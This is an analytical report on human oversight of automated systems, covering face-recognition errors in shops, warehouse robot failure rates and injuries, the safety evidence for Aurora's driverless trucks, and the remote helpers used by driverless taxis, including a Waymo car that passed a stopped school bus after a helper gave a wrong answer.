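The errors probably don't fall equally on all customers. The FTC says that many face recognition systems produce more false matches for Black and Asian people than for white people, and have higher error rates for women than for men. It couldn't measure this directly at Rite Aid because the company never tracked false matches by group. The FTC relied instead on confidence scores, and found that low-scoring alerts, which are more often wrong, were significantly more common in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group. About 80% of all Rite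 Aid shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with face recognition were in other areas. Even if the software had been equally accurate for everyone, it would have led to more false accusations in those other areas because it scanned more people there.

In Britain, the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) acknowledged historical bias in an algorithm that police forces use to search stored images. Facewatch uses a different system, so this is evidence that the problem persists in current use, but not of how large it is in shops. Webster could not be fully confident that the Foodstuffs software was free of bias against Māori and Pacific people, because its developers had not trained it on New Zealand's population. The trial could not resolve this doubt because the shops did not adequately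 record the ethnicity of the people they misidentified. He now expects Foodstuffs to monitor how skin tone affects the accuracy of matches and how staff respond to them.

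## Robots that pick and stow goods in warehouses

Warehouses are a relatively low-risk place to automate because a robot that makes a mistake usually drops an item or leaves it where it was. Even so, companies automated carrying goods long before handling them, and people still do most of the handling.

### Why the shelves moved first

The wheeled robots that Amazon acquired with Kiva carry a whole set of shelves to a worker, who stands in one place and picks or restocks the items by hand (Oitzman, 2025, *Amazon's Vulcan robot uses force sensing to stow items*). The robots don't need to identify the items they carry, and Amazon could design the floor around them, with Kiva's bar codes for navigation and a fence to keep people out. Someone still has to enter the fenced area when a toy falls off a shelf or the robots jam. Fortune (2019) described an employee who did this wearing a light-up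 belt that made the nearest robots stop and the others slow down or change route.

A robot arm that handles goods needs to know about the items it is handling. A single Amazon warehouse can stock more than a million different products, and new ones arrive all the time. The catalogue gives only approximate sizes and weights, and may not record whether an item is stiff or soft. Items on a full shelf also block one another from view.

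Many warehouses still divide the work between robots and people. At a warehouse in Torrance, California, 170 robots made by AutoStore carry boxes of Puma clothing and shoes around a storage grid. The Los Angeles Times' *How an army of rolling robots acts as Santa's little helpers* (2026) reports that nearly 100 people also work there, who help load the grid and pack individual orders by hand.

### From the camera to the shelf

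*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes how Amazon automated one of these manual jobs: putting new stock into crowded fabric compartments. People were doing this more than 14 billion times a year.

A person still starts the process by taking each item out of a plastic tote and checking it for damage. This worker holds back anything the robot can't handle, such as liquids, and puts the rest on a conveyor. One worker feeds three robots, and each robot has a rack of 32 items to choose from.

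When a set of shelves arrives, four pairs of cameras photograph it. The software finds the edges of each compartment, outlines each item inside and estimates how far back it sits. Elastic bands across the front hide part of the view, so Amazon's engineers trained the software on images with and without bands until it could infer what was behind them. To estimate the free space, one method subtracts the total width of the items from the width of the compartment. But clothes and soft toys compress, and estimates from camera images alone underestimated the free space by 3.6 centimetres on average.

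The planning software compares the items in the rack with up to 52 compartments. For each possible match, it weighs the chance of success against the time the attempt would take. The robot can put some items straight into a gap, but in fuller compartments it first has to push the contents aside with a thin aluminium plank.

One arm hooks the bands out of the way. Another holds the new item between two paddles with small built-in conveyor belts, and pushes with the plank. A force sensor measures the resistance so the robot can work out how much room it has made. According to Amazon, Aaron Parness, one of the paper's authors, calls typical robots "numb and dumb" because they either stop or smash through when they hit something unexpected.

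If there is too little room, the robot keeps the item and sends it back to the rack for another attempt. Otherwise, the belts feed the item into the compartment, and the gap between the paddles shows whether the item has left the gripper. The cameras then take new pictures.

To pick items, Amazon's Vulcan robot uses an arm with a camera and a suction cup. The software selects the item and the best spot to grip it, and the camera then checks that the arm has pulled out only the right item, according to Progressive Grocer's *Amazon Introduces 1st Robot With Sense of Touch*.

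### What happened in 100,000 attempts

Amazon's stowing robots had placed more than 500,000 items in a working warehouse by the time Hudson and colleagues published their results. Human observers checked the outcomes of the most recent 100,000 attempts.

| Outcome | Share of attempts | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Item stowed correctly | 85.86% | None |
| Item not stowed but still in the gripper | 9.31% | The robot loses up to 20 seconds and the item goes back to the rack |
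| Something fell to the floor | 3.77% | A person has to deal with it |
| Other defect, such as an item sticking out | 0.82% | It may cause trouble when the shelves move |
| Damaged goods | 0.24% | The item is lost |

The robot succeeded in 91% of attempts when the item could go straight into a gap, but only 67% when it had to sweep other goods aside first. Including time lost on failures, each item stowed took about 23 seconds of robot time with a sweep and about 12 with a straight insertion.

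In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, and people on the same floor stowed 243. The robots' target is 300. People stowed small items quickly but were slower with large ones and when they had to crouch or climb a step ladder. The comparison somewhat overstates the robots' performance, because a person had already removed the unsuitable goods and laid out the rest.

Three robots at that speed do the work of about 2.8 people. They need one worker to feed them, and at the failure rates in the table they would produce about 38 defects an hour. If each defect takes a person a minute to fix, feeding the robots and fixing their defects takes about 1.6 people. Most of the remaining saving therefore depends on reducing drops.

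Elastic bands were the leading cause of drops, accounting for 19% of them according to the paper. In 4.8% of attempts, the robot failed to clear the bands completely, and a band could then fling the item back out. The software continued anyway, because 60% of these attempts still succeeded and trying took only a few more seconds. But the 19% share implies that about 15% of these attempts dropped an item on the floor, compared with about 3% of the others, so continuing risked more than lost time. The engineers planned to make the robot give up sooner.

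Falls also caused more than a quarter of the damage. Another 14% occurred when the pages of books caught on a neighbouring item and folded back.

### Faster on identical parts, slower in a shop

Results improve when all the objects are the same. *Pickalo* (2026) tested an arm that picks copies of one known part out of a bin, so the arm did not have to recognise unfamiliar products. In 30 half-hour runs, it achieved a median of 600 picks an hour and a success rate of 97%, although it slowed down as the bin emptied.

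High accuracy doesn't help much if the robot is slow. *From Pixels to Shelf* (2025) describes a mobile robot that stocks supermarket shelves. The robot placed 98.3% of objects successfully but took 68 seconds per item, about ten times as long as a person.

Nomagic, a Polish company, uses a newer kind of model, a vision-language-action model, at the Swiss online retailer Brack.Alltron. Zollo and Zemel found this type of model to be poorly calibrated in simulation. Kahn (2026), in *Nomagic's new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success*, reports that the company uses it for the situations in which its robots most often get stuck and that, by the company's own figures, calls for human help caused by the robots have roughly halved. Without the starting rate, it is hard to say how much labour this saves. Nomagic concedes that the model does not succeed 99.9% of the time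 on its own. Older control software around it catches errors and enforces safety limits.

### Amazon's arms today

Amazon has more than a million robots, but that total includes machines that carry shelves as well as machines that handle goods. The Robin arm lifts packages out of a pile with eight suction cups, and the Cardinal arm packs them into carts. A warehouse manager in Tracy, California, says one Robin does the work of two to seven manual sorters (Realtid, *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv*). Amazon's engineers are still improving these arms. In *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025) reduced failed picks by 20% in a test of more than 2 million picks, so if 5 in 100 picks failed before, 4 would fail now.

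Sealed packages are easier for robots to handle than the loose products in crowded compartments that Amazon's Vulcan is designed for. Vulcan can handle about 75% of the types of item in stock, and in Spokane, Washington, it works on the top and bottom shelves, according to Digital Commerce 360. Fortune reported in May 2025 that Amazon would introduce it at more sites in 2026. By October 2026 it was still working only in Spokane and Hamburg, and Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) gave 2027 as the date for wider use. Even so, Amazon expects to more than double its total number of robotic arms this year.

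Amazon has, however, withdrawn one system, Blue Jay, which coordinated several robotic arms. It announced Blue Jay in Greenawalt's *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (2025), then added a note in February 2026 saying that it no longer used the system in its operations. Finviz, relaying a report by Business Insider, says the project ended in January, about three months after its launch, because of high costs and difficulties with manufacturing and installation. Amazon plans to reuse parts of the technology.

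### How one person covers ten robots

A robot that can't finish a pick needs help from a person. Brightpick's *How Reliable Is Robotic Picking in Real Warehouse Operations?* describes two ways to provide it. A remote operator can guide the robot through the pick, or the robot can carry the whole box to a worker, who takes the item out by hand. Plus One Robotics also uses remote helpers, whom it calls Crew Chiefs. In RoboticsTomorrow's *Plus One Robotics Reaches 1 Billion Picks* (2024), the company claims that its robots and Crew Chiefs together pick with over 99% accuracy. Someone on site still has to deal with dropped items and jams.

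How often a robot calls for help determines how many robots one person can cover. Suppose a robot attempts 600 picks an hour and calls for help with 1% of them, or 6 picks an hour. If each call takes one minute, the robot needs 6 minutes of a helper's time every hour, so one person can cover at most 10 robots.

| Picks that need help | Calls per robot per hour | Most robots per person, 1 minute a call | Most robots per person, 5 minutes a call |
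|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
| 1% | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.5% | 3 | 20 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 0.6 | 100 | 20 |

As with trucks caught in the same snowstorm, calls arrive together, so the real numbers are lower.

Markus Wulfmeier, Nomagic's chief scientist, told Kahn that a robot often stops making economic sense if it needs a person even once an hour. At 600 picks an hour, that means help with only 0.17% of picks. A one-minute remote call each hour would cost far too little to have this effect. His warning makes more sense if someone must walk to the robot and restart it while goods pile up behind it, or if the site has too few robots to keep a helper busy. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reports similar industry advice that engineers should design a robot from the start to run for at least an hour without help, because this is hard to add later.

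Software can also make some of the decisions about when to send someone. *Eluna* (2026) describes an Amazon program that monitors robotic conveyor stations, where a fault can slow the whole building within minutes. Operators used to read the dashboards and look up the procedure themselves. At one warehouse, the program processed about 8,000 triggers and produced 3,435 alerts and 1,078 maintenance tickets.

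### Why warehouses can thin out supervision early

Most failed picks do little harm. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) points out that the robot can try again if the item stays undamaged in its box. An item on the floor may block other robots, and picking two items instead of one causes errors later in the process. Damage is worse, since someone has to remove and replace the goods. But a company can count and budget for all of these costs, unlike those of a crash on a motorway or a strike on the wrong target.

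Some companies can already let robots work when nobody is there, because an arm can stop safely and with little disruption. If a robot gets stuck at 2 am, the result may be no more than a few late orders. Brightpick says its robots pick orders overnight without staff and store them for packing in the morning (Robotics & Automation News, 2025). Brack.Alltron's owner says its robots work through nights and Sundays.

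This applies to arms that work apart from people. Driverless forklifts are heavy and share space with workers, and CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* describes a case in which one killed a worker.

### Fewer broken bones, more strains

Robots can change how often people get hurt doing their own part of the job, even where accidents with the machines are rare. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood (2023) compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots and found that robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones. Severe injuries include broken bones and falls that keep people off work, while non-severe ones include sprains and repetitive strain, which often put people on lighter duties.

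If a warehouse had 100 injuries of each kind before, it would now have 60 severe and 177 non-severe. The total would fall only if severe injuries had been nearly twice as common as non-severe ones.

Robots take over much of the walking and heavy lifting, but the remaining work is faster and more repetitive. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) attributes at least part of the increase in minor injuries to the pace. The increase was sharpest in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays. The study also draws on thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Those at robotic sites found the job less exhausting, but some had to pick two to three times as many items an hour.

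Other figures seem to contradict the fall in severe injuries. OnLabor reports that a coalition of unions counted 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, a rate 54% higher than at its other sites. The coalition's "serious" category probably includes injuries that led to lighter duties, which the researchers counted as non-severe. The coalition also compared the two groups of sites directly, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap. Senator Bernie Sanders has cited internal Amazon data in which the injury rate was 28% higher at robotic sites than elsewhere.

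Amazon rejects these conclusions and says that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of recordable incidents and of incidents that led to lost working time. It also says that its overall rate of recordable incidents has fallen by 43% since 2019, according to iProUP's *Amazon amplía su flota de robots y crecen las dudas*. Because that figure covers the whole company, it doesn't show whether robots caused the fall.

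Ravindran and colleagues first released their findings in 2023, before Vulcan entered service, so the findings can't show how a robot that handles individual items affects injuries. Vulcan could spare workers from climbing ladders and crouching. But Hudson and colleagues estimate that people would stow 4.5% faster if robots filled the top rows, and Ravindran and colleagues partly blame a faster pace for the strains.

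## Driverless freight trucks

A loaded truck on a motorway has to keep driving until it reaches a safe place to pull over, whereas a warehouse arm that can't finish a pick can stop where it is. The truck's mistakes can also kill people. Even so, Aurora Innovation, a Pittsburgh company, has used software to drive freight trucks across the southern United States since 2025, and in July 2026 it introduced trucks that need nobody in the cab.

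### From the lidar to the brakes

Aurora combines sensors because each type has weaknesses. According to Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), cameras read traffic lights, signs and lane markings, while radar works better in rain and fog. Conventional lidar works at short and medium range. For longer distances, Aurora has developed a lidar called FirstLight, which emits a beam of changing frequency instead of short pulses. An object's movement shifts the frequency of the reflection, so the software gets the object's speed immediately, without comparing several positions.

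A longer sensor range gives the truck more time to react. FirstLight can detect an object more than 450 metres away, which a truck at Aurora's usual cruising speed of 65 mph (105 km/h) would take about 15 seconds to reach. The truck in the opening example had only four seconds. The sensors on the newest trucks reach up to a kilometre, or 34 seconds at that speed, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026). A loaded truck travelling at 65 mph needs well over 100 metres to stop.

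The software locates the truck on a detailed map that includes fixed features such as traffic lights and speed limits. It then tracks the other vehicles and plans a path, which it keeps revising as they brake, accelerate or change lanes. Their behaviour depends partly on the truck's own. If the truck slows slightly, a driver on the slip road may take this as an invitation to merge.

Aurora's planning software combines fixed rules with behaviour learned from recordings of expert drivers. Engineers write some traffic laws into it as "invariants", such as stopping at a red light, and the learned behaviour must stay within them. The invariants make it easier to check that the truck will obey the law, but the red-light rule works only if the cameras detect the light.

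### When the truck has to stop

Aurora started with narrow operating limits and has widened them with new software. The first release covered the route between Dallas and Houston, the second added driving at night, and the third added El Paso. At launch, the trucks could drive themselves in sustained winds of up to 25 mph, and Aurora did not send them out on icy roads. In a February press release, Aurora (2026) said that bad weather constrained driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025, and announced software that could handle rain, fog and heavy wind.

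The trucks have backup systems for steering, braking, power, communication and computing, so one failure should not leave them out of control. If a sensor gets dirty, nozzles clean it with air and washer fluid. If that doesn't work, the truck slows down or pulls over. If a tyre bursts, the software checks what still works, then slows the truck or pulls it over.

Stopping on the shoulder of a busy motorway is dangerous, so the truck tries to reach a chosen stopping place on a side road. If the fault clears on the way, it continues its journey. Once it has stopped, it may need clearance from one of Aurora's remote staff, who can advise the truck but can't drive it. After a collision, the truck immobilises itself so that rescuers can approach safely.

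### Who signs the safety case

In its safety case, Aurora claims that its trucks are acceptably safe on public roads. It supports this with smaller claims about normal driving, faults, cyberattacks and how the company handles safety problems, and backs each one with evidence such as test results. A truck with a trained driver on board needs a different safety case from one without, because the driver can take over.

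The engineers "close" a claim when the truck passes the relevant tests. If it fails, they can fix the problem or reduce the risk, or Aurora's Safety Review Board can accept the risk as it stands. The company's own senior leaders make up the board, which makes the final decision to launch. According to the safety report, Aurora compares the truck's performance with an acceptable level, but the report doesn't give that level as a number of crashes per mile.

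Several outsiders have reviewed parts of this process. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, audited Aurora's safety management over two months in 2024, at Aurora's request. After examining documents and interviewing staff, it concluded that Aurora exceeded industry guidance. The audit is evidence about how Aurora manages safety but not about how often its trucks crash. An advisory board of transport safety experts meets Aurora monthly but doesn't approve the launch. Lockridge (2026), in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*, also mentions a review of the safety case by a company called Edge Case.

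Aurora shared the safety case for its first launch with the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and several Texas agencies, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Debuts First Driverless Trucking Service in US*. Receiving the safety case did not mean that the agencies approved it, and the decision to launch remained with Aurora.

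### The observer who came back

Aurora announced its driverless service between Dallas and Houston on 1 May 2025. By then, its trucks had covered 3 million miles with people on board over a four-year pilot, but little more than 1,200 miles without a driver. A couple of weeks later Paccar, which had built the trucks, asked Aurora to put an observer back in the cab. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, said Paccar had asked because of prototype parts in the truck, and that the software didn't need the observer.

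Aurora continued to call these trips driverless. Its executives told investors in February 2026 that the observer "does not operate" the truck and has no responsibility to do so, according to MarketBeat. If observers never intervene, the mileage is as informative as it would be with an empty cab. Observers who would grab the wheel in an emergency are on the loop, and the mileage then partly reflects their driving.

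The fleet was also small. Trucking Dive reported that in autumn 2025 Aurora had five trucks in regular driverless service and had passed 100,000 driverless miles. The total reached about 250,000 miles by January 2026 and nearly 440,000 by the end of June, roughly what four long-haul drivers cover in a year. The June figure comes from the bank Morgan Stanley, as quoted in FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware*.

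On 22 July 2026 Aurora launched its second-generation trucks, which run without an observer. A roadside assistance specialist may still sit in the back seat on longer routes to deal with breakdowns, but Aurora says this person doesn't monitor the driving. Aurora removed the observer by using International trucks, which another company, Roush, fits with Aurora's equipment. Paccar and Volvo, which also build trucks for Aurora's software, had not fully approved running without an observer, according to FreightWaves. Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reports that Paccar's chief executive said a few days after the launch that the company had no plan yet to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks.

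Aurora wanted 200 trucks without observers by the end of 2026, but production has been slow. finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026) attributes this to late hardware deliveries and quality checks on components. On 28 October Aurora said it had built more than 20 of the trucks and expected to reach 20 a week in early December. Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* still gave 200 as the year-end figure. That looks unlikely, because Aurora will have about 150 trucks by the new year if output rises steadily to 20 a week by early December and stays there.

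### What 440,000 miles can prove

Even a perfect record over this distance would say little about deadly crashes, because they are so rare. Suppose that a fleet drives n miles without a certain kind of event, such as a serious crash. If the true rate is r events per mile, the probability of such a clean record is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so we can be 95% confident that

r < 3/n.

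Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to Aurora's mileage and to a much larger total.

| Miles without an event | Highest rate consistent with the record, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100,000 (autumn 2025) | 30 per million miles |
| 250,000 (January 2026) | 12 per million miles |
| 440,000 (June 2026) | about 7 per million miles |
| 200 million | 1.5 per 100 million miles |

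Human-driven heavy trucks in the United States have very roughly 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The June figure rules out only rates more than 450 times as high. To show that its trucks have a lower rate than human-driven ones, Aurora would need about 200 million miles without a fatal crash. If each truck drives 200,000 miles a year, a fleet of 200 would cover that distance in five years, and a fleet of 1,000 in one year.

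It could easily take longer. Even if the trucks were twice as safe as human drivers, with 0.75 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, they would have only a 22% chance of driving 200 million miles without a fatal crash. A single fatal crash would raise the required distance to about 316 million miles.

Aurora also keeps changing the trucks. By February 2026 it had issued four software releases since the launch, and in July it introduced new hardware. Because a new release can fix one problem and create another, miles driven by an older version are useful evidence only to the extent that the new version drives in the same way.

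Aurora describes its record in terms of collisions "attributed" to the Aurora Driver, which excludes those it blames on others. Crash rates for human drivers normally include collisions that were not their fault, so a fair comparison must count all of Aurora's collisions and use human crash rates from similar roads and weather. The attributed rate can also leave out crashes that the truck helped to cause. If a truck mistakenly brakes sharply for a plastic bag and a car hits it from behind, the police may blame the car's driver. If two such collisions and no others happened in 440,000 miles, the attributed rate would be zero, but the total rate would be 4.5 per million miles.

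### What simulation can add

Aurora can't drive hundreds of millions of miles before it launches, so it relies heavily on simulation. For its first route, it examined fatal collisions involving human-driven heavy trucks between Dallas and Houston from 2018 to 2022. In 29 of them, its software, the Aurora Driver, could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash. Engineers recreated these crashes in simulation, and Aurora reports that the Aurora Driver would have prevented all 29.

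This is encouraging, since these are the sort of crashes the trucks need to avoid. But 29 crashes is a small number. Even if the simulations were perfect and the crashes were a random sample, the software could still fail to prevent up to about 10% of such crashes, by the same 95% standard. The engineers also had to reconstruct each crash from the available data. And the test only includes crashes that people caused, so it can't show how often the software would cause a crash that a human driver would have avoided.

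Crashes of this second kind are hard to test for because engineers have to imagine them first. Aurora gives the example of a truck carrying a wind-turbine blade. Its software can now handle such a load, but might have tracked it wrongly and driven unsafely if the engineers had never thought of it. The company looks for other gaps by brainstorming, generating thousands of variations on known types of crash, and staging rare events on closed tracks. Some tests involve people lying on the road in various positions, including some its trucks had never encountered in traffic.

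Less severe events are also useful evidence because they happen more often. If the trucks braked hard once every 10,000 miles, they would do so 44 times in 440,000 miles, enough to estimate the rate to within about a third. Aurora monitors hard braking for this reason and investigates unexpected increases. The company can use this rate to detect quickly that a new release has made the driving worse. The rate is a weaker guide to deaths, because a truck that fails to see a pedestrian doesn't brake at all, and nobody knows whether software that brakes hard half as often as people also kills half as often.

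The evidence so far makes Aurora's safety claim plausible, but it doesn't show that the trucks are safer than human drivers. Simulations and track tests give some reason to think they are, but the trucks have driven only enough miles to rule out a very poor safety record.

### Fifteen hours instead of twenty-six

Driverless trucks are economically attractive mainly because a machine doesn't need to rest. American truck drivers may drive for at most 11 hours before they must take 10 hours off. Aurora's (2026) slides for a California state commission present this limit as one of the industry's main problems.

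The limit on driving hours matters most on long routes such as the 1,000 miles between Fort Worth and Phoenix, which Aurora cleared for driverless trucks in February 2026. At a steady 65 mph, the drive takes 15.4 hours. A human driver can cover 715 miles in 11 hours, must then rest for 10, and needs another 4.4 hours to finish. With a compulsory half-hour break, the trip takes nearly 26 hours. The driverless truck therefore takes about 40% less time, a slightly smaller saving than Aurora claims when it says it can cut transit times "nearly in half". Two people taking turns could also drive almost without stopping, but the haulier would have to pay both.

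A truck also earns more if it spends less time parked. In a press release about a new customer, Value Truck, Aurora promotes round-the-clock driving on the routes from Dallas to Laredo and from Fort Worth to Phoenix. Value Truck plans to move its own drivers to local freight. The advantage of driverless trucks is much smaller on short routes that a person can finish in one shift, because the limit on driving hours doesn't slow the delivery. Time lost to bad weather also reduces the advantage.

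Aurora needs many more trucks to make driverless freight profitable. In the second quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $2 million and lost $270 million, according to Transport Topics. Its second-generation equipment costs half as much to build as the first, and Aurora designed it to last a million miles. The haulier Hirschbach signed a preliminary agreement in April to buy 500 trucks that run Aurora's software, with deliveries due to start in 2027.

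### Starting on private roads

Kodiak, one of Aurora's American competitors, first ran trucks with nobody in the cab on private roads in West Texas, where they carried sand to oil wells. These roads have less traffic and the trucks drive more slowly, so a truck can often just stop when its software can't handle a situation. Like Amazon's fenced warehouse floors, the private roads are a simpler setting for automation but limit the range of work the machines can do.

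This let Kodiak run with empty cabs before Aurora had solved the observer problem. But a safe record on oilfield roads is weak evidence that a truck can merge safely into fast traffic, and those roads don't include the long motorway trips on which limits on drivers' hours cost hauliers most. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reports that Kodiak's founder is now giving priority to motorway driving, which brings the company closer to Aurora's approach.

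### Warning triangles and lawsuits

Texas has allowed vehicles without a human driver since 2017, which helps explain why Aurora launched there. A state law passed in 2025 requires companies to get authorisation. Federal law does not require a government agency to approve the driving software before a truck uses public roads, but federal rules written for human drivers still apply.

One of those rules requires the driver of a truck stopped on the shoulder of a motorway to place warning triangles around it, which a driverless truck can't do. In October 2026 FMCSA granted an exemption that lets highly automated trucks use flashing beacons on the cab instead. Aurora says it demonstrated that the beacons would probably be at least as safe as the triangles. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers who own their vehicles, had opposed the exemption. Its president,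 Todd Spencer, accused the industry of fighting "even minimal transparency and accountability" and said the agency was putting technology profits ahead of road safety and truckers' livelihoods. The Truck Safety Coalition, a campaign group, objected that companies were experimenting on public roads while releasing very little information.

Aurora has offered the regulator evidence about the beacons, but the complaint about information is harder to dismiss. Aurora publishes a long safety report and must report crashes to federal regulators, but the published report explains its procedures in far more detail than its results. To check the company's safety claim, outsiders would need the total number of collisions, the mileage of each software version and the level of risk that Aurora accepts.

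Hauliers respond to concerns about drivers' livelihoods by saying that autonomous trucks will take the least popular work. Richard Stocking, Hirschbach's chief executive, says they will give his drivers "better lives" by handling longer and less desirable routes. The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, wants to stop the trucks in California, where they were not previously allowed. In August 2026, days after the union sued to have the state's new rules repealed, California issued its first permits for testing autonomous trucks to Aurora and Kodiak (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

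## Remote helpers for driverless vehicles

When an Aurora truck reaches a road closure that it can't interpret, it sends a request for advice to a person in an office in Texas or Pennsylvania. Driverless taxis have similar helpers. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compares Aurora's helpers to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. His letter was one of seven that American companies sent in early 2026 to US Senator Edward Markey, who had asked who these helpers are, where they work and how often the vehicles need them.

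### From the question to the answer

Motional's letter describes a taxi that meets unusual traffic controls where it is due to pick up a passenger. The taxi stops and sends the remote centre the view from its outside cameras and sensors, along with a plan for getting through. A helper approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around the blockage. The taxi's software then rechecks the surroundings and carries out the manoeuvre only if it determines that doing so is safe.

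Waymo runs more than 3,000 driverless taxis in six American cities. A car can request advice even when its software is confident enough to continue, and the software keeps trying to resolve the question while it waits. In a letter, Waymo claims that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before a helper answers. Otherwise, an available helper trained for that type of question replies, on average within seconds, then returns to a pool to wait for the next car. A question may be as simple as whether a passenger has left the taxi dirty, or it may be about how to get past an obstacle. In one case, a helper suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to cross it.

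A helper who approves a plan is in the loop only for that decision. Nobody at Waymo watches the car between requests, and Tesla's helpers also connect to a car only when software assigns them a request. This kind of help can therefore correct a mistake only if the car's software detects that it may be wrong and requests help.

### Advice and remote driving

In all these cases the helper advises and the vehicle drives itself, which makes it remote assistance. Tesla also allows remote driving. Its helpers can take control of a car that is stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph, and then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). In its letter, Tesla calls this a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for somebody to reach it. Waymo has a tool that lets a helper make a stopped car creep off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, but says nobody has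 used it outside training. The other five companies say their helpers can't drive the vehicles.

Delay is far more dangerous in remote driving than in remote assistance. The remote driver sees the road slightly late, and each command takes time to reach the car. If the two delays add up to 300 milliseconds, a car travelling at 10 mph moves 1.3 metres in that time, and one at 65 mph moves almost 9 metres. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but reports that nobody has established a similar limit for remote assistance. A vehicle that only receives advice still brakes for itself, so a short delay matters only if the scene changes before the advice arrives.

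### What the companies told the Senate

The table combines the companies' letters with figures that they later gave Markey's staff.

| Company | Where the helpers work | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 to the helper, 80 back |
| Nuro | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given |
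| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 |

None of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles need help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, and May Mobility said such numbers aren't comparable between companies and could mislead. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. The drop suggests its software has improved at getting around obstacles, but the share would also have fallen if other kinds of request had become more common.

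Waymo has disclosed that it has about 70 helpers on duty at any given time, which adds up to 11,760 hours of work a week. Its cars make about 400,000 paid trips a week, so the average trip can't use more than 1.8 minutes of a helper's time. The real figure must be lower, because helpers spend some of their shift waiting for requests.

Markey argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. Waymo replies that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well the software drives, since the software resolves most of them itself. That is a fair objection to the raw number, but Markey also asked what proportion of requests led a person to change the vehicle's plan, and Waymo withheld both figures.

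Waymo is the only company in the inquiry that uses helpers abroad. About half of its helpers work in the Philippines, and they need a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one. Waymo trains them in local American road rules and has a team in the United States handle collisions and other complex events. The distance adds only a fifth of a second, round trip, to an exchange that takes several seconds, though Markey's office considers the added delay a safety risk. The report's objections about licences and foreign data-protection law are harder to answer because they don't depend on the delay.

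### A wrong answer in Austin

The companies mainly reply that their vehicles don't depend on the helpers for safety. If nobody answers, an Aurora truck should pull off the motorway by itself, and a Zoox taxi can pull over without any connection. If a helper gives dangerous advice, the vehicle should reject it. Waymo adds that TÜV SÜD, which had also audited Aurora, reviewed Waymo's remote assistance in 2025 and confirmed that it followed industry best practice.

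On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, acted on bad advice. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates transport accidents, is examining the case. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 am a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires traffic to stop in this situation. The Waymo car, empty and coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop.

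The car then sent its remote helpers the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A helper in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved, and nobody was hurt.

The case contradicts the claim that a vehicle will reject dangerous advice, though it is consistent with the claim that a vehicle can cope without an answer, since the car was safe while it waited. The software can reject a route if it detects a cyclist in the way. In Austin the lane was probably clear, and the answer removed the only reason to wait, which was the signal the car had asked about.

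A car can still treat an answer as evidence rather than as an order. Suppose the car was 90% sure that the signals were active, and that helpers get such questions wrong 2% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%.

The car should stay where it is even at a probability of 16%, because waiting delays it by perhaps half a minute, while driving on could kill a child. If a second helper also answers "No", the probability falls to about 0.4%, provided that the two helpers make their mistakes independently. They may not, because both see the same images, like shop staff who check the same pair of faces. A second opinion also takes up more staff time.

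Markey's office used the case to ask whether the helper had an American licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. The NTSB's account makes it unlikely that distance was the problem, since the helper was in Michigan and the car was standing still. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* still listed the case as ongoing in June 2026. Waymo had announced a recall in December 2025 to update the software of 3,067 vehicles, after earlier reports of its cars passing school buses. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin on 25 March.

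### Seventy helpers for 3,000 cars

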